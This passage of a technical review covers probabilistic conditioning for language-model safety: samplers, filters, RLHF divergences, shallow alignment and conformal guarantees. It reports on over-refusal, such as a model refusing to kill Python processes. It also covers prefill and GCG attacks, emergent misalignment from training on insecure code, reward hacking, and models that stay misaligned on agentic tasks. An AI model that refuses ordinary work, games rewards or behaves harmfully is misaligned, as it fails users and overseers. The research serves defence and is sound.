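| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

At α = 0.05, the filter changed 17% of answers without any measurable gain in safety. If the target held, only about four of those 17 percentage points were safe answers, so the filter must have altered most of the unsafe answers and left them unsafe. To reach 93.5% harmless, it had to change more than half of all answers. The filter was more selective than the other methods, which changed every answer, but a large safety gain still required many needless changes. The fall in helpfulness is harder to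 interpret, because the judge counted compliance with harmful requests as helpful.

The researchers also added random noise to the values. The filter remained safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they ran Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, which can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22% at each step, and the filter was already safer without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest noise lowered the share of harmless responses from the filter from 93.5% to 87.5%, while Controlled Decoding stayed at 79.5%. The experiment is evidence that the filter is safer at these settings, but not that noise harms it less.

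### Choosing between them

VGB suits tasks with an exact check, few valid answers and a need for variety, such as generating many different programs that pass a test. Its moves must run in sequence, so extra hardware speeds it up less than it speeds up particle methods. The filter suits a chat service whose model is already safe on most prompts and whose users would notice both delays and a change of style. It is a poor choice for prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully, because the bound on needless interventions gives no guarantee there and all 40 candidates may fail.

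VGB converges to the posterior for whatever the judge accepts, so neither a longer walk nor extra particles in filtering can remove harmful answers that the judge passes. If the judge in the four-answer example wrongly rejects half of the safe answers that start with "Sure", safe answers with that opening become half as common relative to the other safe answers.

The filter has no final check, so the judge's mistakes affect it through the training labels and the choice of threshold. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with their judge on 256 of 280 examples. When the judge wrongly labels a safe answer as harmful, the network learns to steer away from similar text. These interventions do not count as needless under the target rate α, because the held-out set contains only answers that the judge labeled safe. When the judge wrongly labels a harmful answer as safe, an intervention on that answer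 counts as needless during calibration. The same judge also scored the final results, so its errors carry over into the reported safety rates.

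## Fine-tuned weights as an approximation of the posterior

Sequential Monte Carlo, backtracking and filtering repeat their search for every answer. Fine-tuning does the search once, during training, and stores the result in the model's weights. The trained model writes answers as fast as the base model, with no particles, twist network or deleted tokens. Machine-learning researchers call this amortised inference.

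A fine-tuned model generates text faster than a sampler, but it has only its learned next-token probabilities to rely on. A sampler can spend more computation on a difficult prompt and use importance weights to correct a faulty estimate. The fine-tuned model also has to approximate a different posterior for every prompt with a single network, including prompts that never appeared in training.

### Two ways to miss the target

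Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, samples answers from the model being trained and raises the penalised reward J. By the identity for J, raising J lowers the reverse KL divergence D_KL(q ‖ σ).

A simpler method is to filter the base model's answers by rejection sampling and fine-tune on those that pass. These answers are exact samples from σ, and the usual next-token loss on them, −E_σ[log q], differs from the forward KL divergence D_KL(σ ‖ q) only by a constant. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises the same divergence, but can also learn from inexact samples by importance-weighting them.

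If the network can represent σ on every prompt, both orders have the same minimum. Suppose instead that a small network cannot distinguish between two equally common requests, how to kill a Python process and how to kill a neighbour. The base model complies with either request 95% of the time and refuses otherwise. Complying with the first request is harmless, so the posterior probability of complying with it is still 95%, but for the second request it is zero. The network has to use the same probability of complying for both.

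Minimising forward KL gives the average of the two posteriors, so the network complies 47.5% of the time, even when the user asks about the neighbour. Reverse KL is infinite unless the network always refuses, even when the user asks about Python. With a yes-or-no reward instead of a strict condition, minimising reverse KL gives an 11% chance of complying at β = 0.1 and 0.09% at β = 0.05. When the network is too weak to match the posterior, filtered training therefore tends to produce harmful answers, and PPO tends to produce too many refusals.

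*Conditioning Predictive Models* also attributes the reduced variety of RLHF models' outputs to the order of the arguments in the KL divergence, and gives the example of a model trained to avoid harm that refuses innocuous requests. Claude 2.1's refusal to kill Python processes fits this pattern, though a faulty reward model could also produce such refusals.

### Two-sided bounds on log Z

To measure how far a trained model is from the posterior, one needs log Z:

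D_KL(q ‖ σ) = E_q[ log( q / (p0 · φ) ) ] + log Z

D_KL(σ ‖ q) = E_σ[ log( (p0 · φ) / q ) ] − log Z

Zhao and colleagues bound log Z from both sides. For the lower bound, they draw K answers from q and average their importance weights to get Ẑ. The expected value of Ẑ is Z, but the logarithm is concave, so the expected value of log Ẑ is at most log Z.

The upper bound comes from replacing one of the K answers, chosen at random, with an exact sample from σ. This multiplies the probability of any particular set of answers by Ẑ/Z. The average of log(Ẑ/Z) over the new sets is therefore a KL divergence between the new sampling procedure and the original one. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the average of log Ẑ over the new sets is at least log Z. Zhao and colleagues extend this argument to sequential Monte Carlo by keeping the exact sample through every round of resampling.

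In the four-answer example, let q be the sampler that blocks harmful endings and so opens with "Sure" 80% of the time. The true log Z is −0.942.

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.119 | −0.736 |
| 10 | −0.967 | −0.916 |

With K = 1, the distances from log Z to the lower and upper bounds equal the reverse and forward KL divergences, 0.18 and 0.21. More samples narrow the interval. The upper bound requires an exact posterior sample, and rejection sampling takes many draws to find one when Z is small.

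Zhao and colleagues used such bounds to compare PPO and DPG on their three small tasks. The table gives reverse and forward KL divergences in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |

On toxic stories, each method did better on the divergence it minimises. On reviews, DPG had lower average divergences in both directions, but PPO's figures were uncertain (±0.31 and ±0.20). On infilling, PPO's forward divergence was nearly three times DPG's, so it missed much more of the posterior. Correcting PPO's answers would take over a million samples by the exponential rule for importance sampling, compared with about 130 for DPG. This gap reflects both the direction of the KL divergence and the training samples, since DPG learned from exact posterior samples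 on this task and PPO learned only from its own attempts.

### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to start a refusal.

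The exact posterior can look shallow too. Once an answer has begun, σ is still the base model conditioned on harmlessness, so its remaining KL divergence from the base model is −log h_t. If we treat the averages above as a single prompt, the divergence is 1.16 nats over the whole answer but only 0.02 nats after the refusal opening. The base model almost always finishes a refusal safely, so the probabilities of later tokens hardly need to change.

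By contrast, if a harmful opening leaves a 1% chance of a safe ending, the posterior still has to diverge from the base model by 4.6 nats over the later tokens. In the four-answer example, it always ends safely after "Sure". The posterior is undefined only when the opening is harmful enough to fail the check by itself, because h is then zero.

In their main measurement, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models token by token along harmful answers. The KL divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, although a conditioned model would have kept steering towards a safe ending. As they made the chat models start with more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

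They attribute this to the answers used in training. People who write example refusals do not usually begin with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, which seldom open harmfully once it has learned to refuse. Suppose training lowers the chance of "Sure" in the four-answer example to 0.1% but leaves the endings unchanged. Harmful answers that start with "Sure" then make up only 0.075% of all answers, so training seldom corrects their endings. But a user who can start the answer with "Sure" gets a harmful one 75% of the time.

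### Why later tokens receive small updates

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives how much training can change each position. Let H_t be the expected harm of the finished answer after t tokens, if the model in training writes the rest. The score function is ∇ log q(s_t | s_1:t−1), the direction in parameter space that makes token t more likely. The gradient of expected harm at position t is

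E[ Cov( H_t, ∇ log q(s_t | s_1:t−1) ) ],

where the covariance is over candidates for the next token and the outer average is over partial answers from the model. It is a covariance because the score function averages to zero. If earlier tokens have already determined whether the answer is harmful, H_t is the same for every candidate and the gradient is zero. Young calls this point the harm horizon.

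A zero gradient beyond the horizon is not a mistake in itself. The ratio h_t/h_t−1 is 1 there, so the posterior leaves those tokens unchanged too. The trouble comes from the outer average, which gives almost no weight to rare openings. In the four-answer example, we can compute how strongly training changes the number that each token has before the softmax:

| Chance of "Sure" | Gradient for "Sure" | Gradient for the safe ending after "Sure" |
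|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.112 | 0.150 |
| 1% | 0.0069 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |

At first, training corrects the ending even faster than the opening. But if supervised training on refusals has already lowered the probability of "Sure" to 1%, the ending gets an update 80 times smaller. The order of the training stages may therefore affect how deep the alignment goes.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* explains the same pattern for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. In supervised fine-tuning, the update to the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. After "I cannot fulfil your", a base model already gives "request" a high probability, so the update is small. The paper proves that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities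 is at most C · √(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the network. It then shows that the predictions for late tokens stay close to the base model's over many training steps if the learning rate is small enough.

The theorem is more convincing as an idealisation than as a quantitative prediction. In the paper's measurements on Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but the paper describes even values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C, which implies no reduction.

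In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give another reason for weak late gradients. Parameters that affect an early token also affect the text on which all later predictions depend, so they receive gradients from many positions, whereas the last tokens affect little beyond their own loss. They measured a KL divergence between aligned and base Llama models of about 1.8 nats at the start of an answer and 0.5 later. They also looked for "base-favoured" tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model, and lowered their probability during generation. For attacks that force a four-token opening, this cut the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most capability benchmarks.

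Any two different distributions have such tokens, because probabilities sum to one, so finding them doesn't prove that training was incomplete. The correction is also far stronger than conditioning. It kept the KL divergence between 6 and 10 nats at every token, whereas for an answer that has a 1% chance of ending safely, conditioning requires only 4.6 nats in total over the remaining tokens. The correction is useful for blocking the attack, but that does not mean the sampler is close to the posterior.

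Adding the missing examples helps, which is the best evidence that their absence causes the problem. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* repeated this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. After further training on ordinary refusals, the model continued harmfully after 80% of 50-token harmful openings. Training on refusals that follow such openings lowered this to 9%. But the models learned to recover mostly in the situations covered by their training. When the harmful text appeared partway through a refusal instead, the model trained on harmful openings still failed 22% of the time, compared with 3% for a model trained on that case.

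### Rare outputs stop receiving corrections

Reinforcement learning directly lowers an answer's probability only if the model produces that answer during training. It can therefore miss rare harmful answers, such as those with harmful endings after unusual openings. If one answer in a million is harmful, about 99.9% of batches of 1,000 answers contain no harmful ones.

Even with exact gradients, training slows down as harmful answers become rare. Suppose that the model has one parameter per answer and that the total probability of harmful answers is ε. When ε is small, training on expected reward lowers ε at a rate proportional to ε², so reaching 0.1% takes about ten times as long as reaching 1%. In a real network, similar answers share parameters, so correcting one may also correct others, but this is not guaranteed.

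The same effect can protect a safe model when training rewards harmful behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could earn reward by harmful exploitation. Two 7-billion-parameter base models learned harmful exploitation about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or none, because earlier safety training had made the behaviour too rare for the models to discover and for training to reinforce. Chat models did not have this protection in every environment, however.

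### RePULSe

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, which trains a second model to find the answers that the main model now rarely produces. The second model's target is another posterior, this time conditioned on low reward:

q(s | x) · exp(−r/β), rescaled to sum to one.

Here q is the current main model, and β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. The target changes with the main model, so training focuses on the bad answers that are still relatively likely. In limited tests, a target based on the original model worked worse.

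In each training step, the main model writes answers and learns from their rewards in the ordinary way. The second model also writes answers. The algorithm reweights these to match the low-reward target and updates the main model to make them less likely. The second model learns through a version of contrastive twist learning, whose mode-covering loss suits a model that needs to find many kinds of bad answer.

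The simple setting with one adjustable number per answer shows why this should help. Suppose the low-reward target contains only harmful answers and the second model samples from it exactly. The downward pressure on those answers stays nearly constant as ε shrinks, so each halving of ε takes about the same time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, each halving takes about twice as long as the one before.

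In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a small language model, wrote two tokens after "This man is a". Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could compute the total probability of those containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

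The researchers then tested two larger pairs of models on a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts, with 20,000 prompts for training.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
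| Definition of a bad answer | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Held-out test | 10,000 prompts, 5 answers each | 2,500 prompts, 4 answers each |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so its main model received half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. The experiments measured the trade-off between the share of bad answers and the average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. RePULSe offered a better trade-off in the first setting when bad answers were already rare, and more generally in the second. It also seemed more resistant to GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. But that test used only ten prompts, and an attack counted as successful if even one of 1,000 answers was bad.

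The advantage depends on training the main model almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which require longer training, RePULSe could beat baselines trained for the same number of passes through the data. It was far behind baselines trained for twice as many. A main model that is very safe from the start may give the second model too few bad answers to learn from. The reward model both guides training and determines which answers count as bad in the tests, so neither model learns about harm that the reward model misses. At a larger scale, the second model would be dangerous if someone stole or released it, since its purpose is to write bad answers.

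### Many conditions fit the same training data

For each training prompt, the base model and the check fully determine the posterior. But training only measures the model on those prompts, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how the network generalises.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that many different conditions can fit the same rewards. A model rewarded for helpfulness might learn to predict what a very helpful AI would write, or what an AI pretending to be helpful would write. These two models can behave identically in training but very differently later. Similarly, a model rewarded for producing images that people find beautiful might learn to depict a more beautiful world, or only what one particular rater likes.

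The paper also considers it plausible but uncertain that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor, a claim it calls the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. RLHF might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward. A prompt supplies its condition as text, but fine-tuning has to store the condition in the weights, and a complicated condition may be harder to learn than a simple goal. The paper suggests using KL penalties and continued pretraining during RLHF to keep the model predictive. Neither method reveals which condition the model has learned.

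Bayes' rule can make this argument more precise. Suppose the base model's predictions are a mixture over hidden explanations z of who is writing. A set of training examples D then changes the weight of each explanation:

P(z | D) ∝ P(z) · Π_i p0(s_i | x_i, z).

Fine-tuning gives more weight to explanations that make the training examples more likely, and these explanations also affect answers to unrelated prompts. This is only a model of fine-tuning, but experiments can test its predictions.

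### Evidence from narrow fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into code, can make it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. To explain this, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who secretly adds security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is malicious.

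The same account explains why changing the prompt can prevent the effect. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, a model trained on the same code does not become broadly misaligned. Helpful and malicious programmers would both comply with that request, so in the formula the examples no longer favour either explanation. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, training on archaic bird names made a model answer as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states.

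In the discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well, because most insecure code comes from inexperienced programmers and a model trained on it might just as well have become careless. A co-author replies that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason and look deliberate. The commenter disagrees, but accepts that the bird names are harder to explain away.

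Base rates matter less than the objection suggests, because evidence accumulates. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and introduce a flaw in 10% of tasks, while the rest introduce one in 0.5%. One flawed program raises the probability that the programmer is malicious to 17%, two by the same programmer raise it to 80%, and five raise it to over 99.99%. But if careless programmers made the same mistakes as often as malicious ones, no number of examples would be evidence of malice. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how deliberate the flaws look. The critic is right that predictions made in advance would support the theory more.

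Experiments that intervene inside the network offer stronger evidence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after training on misaligned data, using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into separate features. Training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Artificially strengthening single features made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. A search of a million web documents for the origin of these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning selects among patterns the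 base model already contains.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses work by Su and colleagues, who found that examples written in a particular character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than examples that were merely wrong. But their measurements inside the network show only a correlation, because they did not change the persona features to see what happened.

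*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects personas as an explanation. It argues that earlier studies depend heavily on their particular training sets, and that researchers should explain generalisation through the similarity between training data and the base model's internal representations. Bayes' rule is compatible with either view, since z could be a character or a group of similar texts. Both views also imply that predicting the effects of fine-tuning requires knowing how the base model relates the training examples to other text.

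In the most worrying result for safety training, models appear to have learned too narrow a condition. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models became broadly misaligned in realistic training. Standard alignment training then made them behave safely on chat-like prompts, but they remained misaligned on agentic tasks. The training data fitted both "be harmless" and "be harmless in a chat", and the models' behaviour matched the narrower condition. Adding documents that separated reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task) from general bad behaviour eliminated the emergent misalignment. This suggests that the models' background knowledge had shaped the condition they learned.

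A sampler that checks every answer for safety applies the intended condition directly in agentic tasks, if the check works there. A fine-tuned model answers without this check, so developers have to test its behaviour separately in each new setting.

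## What approximation error does to safety guarantees

If a sampler drew answers from the exact posterior σ, and the harmlessness check were always correct, no answer would be harmful. Practical methods fall short of this, sometimes by a lot. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each answer a safety budget, which unsafe text uses up. An answer that exhausts its budget receives an infinite penalty. They prove that an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the budget with probability one, since any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite.

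The implementation replaces the infinite penalty with a large number, and the optimal policy with a search over sampled continuations guided by a learned network. On a standard set of risky prompts, 91.04% of the answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget, compared with 100% from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The theorem still holds for Alpaca-7B, but the search did not find the policy it describes.

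### A finite reward instead of a strict condition

Suppose inference is perfect but the developer uses a reward of 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones. The target is then σ_β, whose odds of harm are the base model's divided by e^(1/β). On a prompt where the base model's probability of a harmless answer is Z = 0.39, setting 1/β = 10 leaves about 7 harmful answers in 100,000. On a prompt with Z = 0.001, the same β leaves 4.3% of answers harmful. Reducing harmful answers to one in a million requires 1/β = 14.3 on the first prompt and 20.7 on the second. Lowering β has no drawback in theory, but Dymetman's experiments showed that training at small β can make the model collapse onto very few answers.

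### Bounds from total variation and KL divergence

Now suppose the target is the strict posterior σ, but the sampler q only approximates it. Since σ gives harmful answers probability zero, the total variation distance directly limits how often q produces them:

q(harmful) ≤ TV(q, σ).

For the forward KL divergence, split q into the chance that an answer is harmless, q(A), and the distribution of its harmless answers, q(s | A). Every answer that σ contains is harmless, and for these q(s) = q(A) · q(s | A). Substituting this into the divergence gives

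D_KL(σ ‖ q) = log( 1/q(A) ) + D_KL(σ ‖ q(· | A)).

The first term measures leakage and the second measures distortion among the harmless answers. The second is never negative, so

q(A) ≥ exp( −D_KL(σ ‖ q) ).

A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore guarantees that at most 1% of answers are harmful. Zhao and colleagues' contrastive twists reached 0.47 nats on one-star reviews. For a strict property, that would guarantee only that at most 37.5% of answers lack it. To guarantee at most one harmful answer in a million, either distance has to be about one in a million.

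No formula can give a better guarantee from the same divergence. If q causes harm one time in a million and otherwise follows σ exactly, its total variation distance from σ and its forward KL divergence are both about one in a million. But nobody can measure the divergence that precisely. Measuring it requires log Z, and some of Zhao and colleagues' divergence estimates were uncertain by 0.2 nats or more.

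A large distance is not evidence of leakage either. The sampler in the three-letter example had a total variation distance of 0.55 at 1,000 letters, but all of its error was distortion, because it never wrote the forbidden letter. A developer who wants to know how often a model leaks is better off estimating that directly.

The reverse divergence, D_KL(q ‖ σ), is infinite if q gives any probability to harmful answers, so it is the same for a model that harms once in a billion answers as for one that harms every time. Replacing σ with σ_β makes the divergence finite, and RLHF training minimises this finite divergence, D_KL(q ‖ σ_β).

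Rare harm barely lowers the RLHF objective J. In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, the maximum of J is 0.906. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and is otherwise perfect, scores 0.902. It produces about 140 times as many harmful answers as σ_β, yet its training curve would look almost the same.

### Judge errors and base rates

Even perfect conditioning only produces answers that the judge accepts. Let a be the share of harmless answers that the judge accepts and b the share of harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, among the accepted answers,

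odds of harm = [(1 − Z)/Z] · (b/a).

Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are harmless, and the judge misclassifies 1% of harmless answers and 1% of harmful ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmless, and the judge accepts 99 of them. It also accepts 99 of the 9,900 harmful ones, so half of the answers it accepts are harmful.

The table compares this judge, used as a strict condition, with a perfect judge used as a reward at β = 0.1.

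| Harmless answers from the base model (Z) | Harmful after conditioning, judge with 1% errors | Harmful after conditioning, perfect judge, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 39% | 1.6% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 4.3% |

With either imperfection, conditioning divides the odds of harm by a fixed factor, 99 for the judge and 22,026 for the reward. A judge with a 1% error rate is therefore about as good as a perfect judge at 1/β = 4.6, and lowering β further with that judge gains almost nothing. To leave one harmful answer in a million at Z = 0.01, the judge could accept only about one in every 100 million harmful answers.

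A less accurate judge that passes 10% of harmful outputs and rejects 10% of harmless ones divides the odds of harm by only nine.

A second judge with independent 1% errors would cut the harmful share at Z = 0.01 from 50% to 1%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two classifiers trained on similar data will probably miss the same kinds of harm. Asking one classifier twice doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

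### Harms that the property leaves out

A judge for violent content does not look for private addresses. Could conditioning on "no violence" make a model reveal more addresses? For any event B,

σ(B) = p0(A and B)/Z ≤ p0(B)/Z.

Conditioning multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/Z, where Z is the probability that the base model's answer has the desired property. Suppose the base model reveals an address in one of every 10,000 answers to a prompt, and we condition it on being non-violent. If 90% of its answers are non-violent, the conditioned model reveals an address in at most about 1.1 of every 10,000 answers. If only 0.1% are non-violent, the limit is 1,000 of every 10,000. The conditioned model reaches the limit when all the base model's answers that reveal an address are non-violent.

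The bound is reassuring only when the property is common. Rohatgi and colleagues call the largest ratio of σ to p0 the coverage coefficient, which is exactly 1/Z for a yes-or-no property. This coefficient also determines how many tries rejection sampling needs, so the prompts that need the most tries are also the ones where conditioning can most increase the probability of unrelated harms.

This is a real advantage over plain reward maximisation. A model that only maximises reward may put all its probability on a single answer that passes the check, even one that the base model would write once in a billion tries. Unfortunately, an approximate sampler inherits the advantage only in part, since

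q(B) ≤ p0(B)/Z + TV(q, σ).

For rare events, the second term is usually much the larger.

### Averages over prompts

The bounds so far apply to one prompt at a time, because σ and Z depend on the prompt. Most published guarantees average over prompts instead. An average harm rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt has a 0.1% risk, or that one prompt in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer. At that average, at most 1% of prompts can have a risk above 10%, by Markov's inequality. This gives some assurance to a user who asks an ordinary question, but none against a person who deliberately searches for the high-risk prompts.

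Risk also adds up over repeated queries. If each answer is harmful with probability u, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − u)^n.

Soft conditioning in the four-answer example leaves a residual risk of 7 in 100,000, so someone who sends the prompt 10,000 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A service that gives a million answers a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of being harmful, has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer on any given day.

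Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues, works with averages. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final exam. They set aside some prompts during training, let the finished model answer them and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

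mean cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m,

where m is the number of held-out prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 1,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 1 and 95% confidence, the mean has to be at least 0.052 below the limit.

An unsafe model then has at most a 5% chance of passing, apart from a small error because the t-test assumes the average is normally distributed. But "unsafe" here means the model's average cost is above the limit, so a model that gives a few terrible answers can still pass if enough of its other answers score as very harmless.

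The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the extra loss terms that Safe RLHF uses to push harmful and harmless answers apart. Adding the same constant to every cost would not change their training loss, so the data do not determine which cost separates harmless answers from harmful ones.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also limits only the expected cost. It argues that requiring every possible answer to be safe would make training focus on the single worst violation, which is brittle. Some methods compromise between limiting the average and limiting the worst case. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions one from the same year that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. Another limits how many examples may fail.

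### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes an aligned model for a new task, the model can lose some of its safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) observe in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit on the average loss can hide serious failures. Suppose the limit allows the log-probability of known safe answers to fall by 0.1 nats on average. If 9% of the safety examples lose 1.1 nats each and the rest lose nothing, the model stays within the limit, but the safe answers to those 9% become a third as likely as before.

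They use a chance constraint instead. For example i in a safety dataset, let d_i be the fall in the log-probability of the safe answer relative to the model before fine-tuning. At most 5% of the examples may have d_i above 0.1. A count like this has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a function that is at least 1 whenever an example fails:

average of max( 1 + 10 · (d_i − 0.1), 0 ) ≤ 0.05.

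With these settings, the function simplifies to max(10 · d_i, 0), so the average of d_i, with negative values counted as zero, must be at most 0.005 nats. This is still a limit on an average, but a much stricter one, because examples that improve cannot offset examples that get worse. At each training step, the algorithm follows the ordinary gradient for the new task if that satisfies the constraint, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy it.

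Entesari and Fazlyab tested this with 1,000 training examples, half of them harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. The table shows the results when the other half was grade-school mathematics. Each cell gives the share of 700 held-out harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, according to a classifier, followed by accuracy on the mathematics.

| Model | Aligned model before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
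|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The constraint kept the harm rate close to its starting level but reduced accuracy on two of the three models. It also remained effective when more of the training data was harmful. On a sentiment task with the smallest model, raising the harmful share of the data from 5% to 50% increased the harm rate from 31% to 34% with the constraint, and from 43% to 55% under ordinary fine-tuning.

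But the starting points were bad. The aligned Llama model gave harmful answers to 79% of the harmful prompts, up from 55% for the original instruct model before the researchers' own alignment step. If a reference model is unsafe, a guarantee relative to it does not ensure safety.

The constraint also concerns the probability of prewritten safe answers, not what the model writes, and that probability can fall sharply on 5% of the examples. The algorithm estimates the constraint from small random batches, so the model can violate it even on the safety dataset. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to make violations less likely.

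### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set a threshold on held-out data so that a chosen error rate stays below a target α. The basic recipe needs n held-out examples with known losses L_1, …, L_n, none above a maximum B. The developer picks the least strict threshold for which

(L_1 + … + L_n + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that the held-out examples and the new one are equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. The new example is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average loss. Because the new example's loss is unknown, the formula uses B, the largest possible loss, in its place. The standard proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

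The bound holds even if the classifier or value network is inaccurate, though a bad one leads to a very strict threshold or a useless filter. The argument does require enough data. With B = 1 and a target of one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 held-out examples with no failures among them.

**Posterior sampling with a risk target.** Emmenegger and colleagues condition a language model on its answer scoring above a threshold, which they choose using conformal prediction. An answer's score is the product of another model's confidence ratings for each of its claims. For every held-out prompt, they draw 20 answers from the base model, label them as true or false, and calculate the error rate among those scoring above each possible threshold.

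This error rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter if the last correct answer drops out before the last wrong one. For each threshold, they therefore use the highest error rate at that threshold or any stricter one.

The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most α if the held-out and new prompts are exchangeable. The expectation averages over the held-out prompts, the new prompt and all the sampled answers. With a finite number of samples, the guarantee applies to a procedure that draws a fixed number of answers and either picks one above the threshold or abstains. It holds for the exact posterior σ only in the limit of infinitely many samples per held-out prompt.

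In tests with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, the method met the target error rate at every level. On the mathematics problems, it gave complete solutions more often than an earlier conformal method that deletes doubtful claims, at least for strict targets.

The guarantee counts abstentions as correct, so if a model abstains on half of its prompts, an overall error rate of 5% allows a 10% error rate among the answers it gives. On the biographies, the share of actual answers with no false claim was slightly lower than with the deletion method. The researchers say this is because the base model knew too little about some people, and conditioning can only select from answers the base model can write.

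Einbinder and colleagues use the same idea to set a threshold for their token filter that limits needless interventions. They collect n safe answers from the base model and record the lowest estimated value each one reaches. They then choose the highest threshold at which the filter would disturb at most (n + 1)α − 1 of these answers, rounded down. With 999 answers and α = 0.05, the limit is 49 answers.

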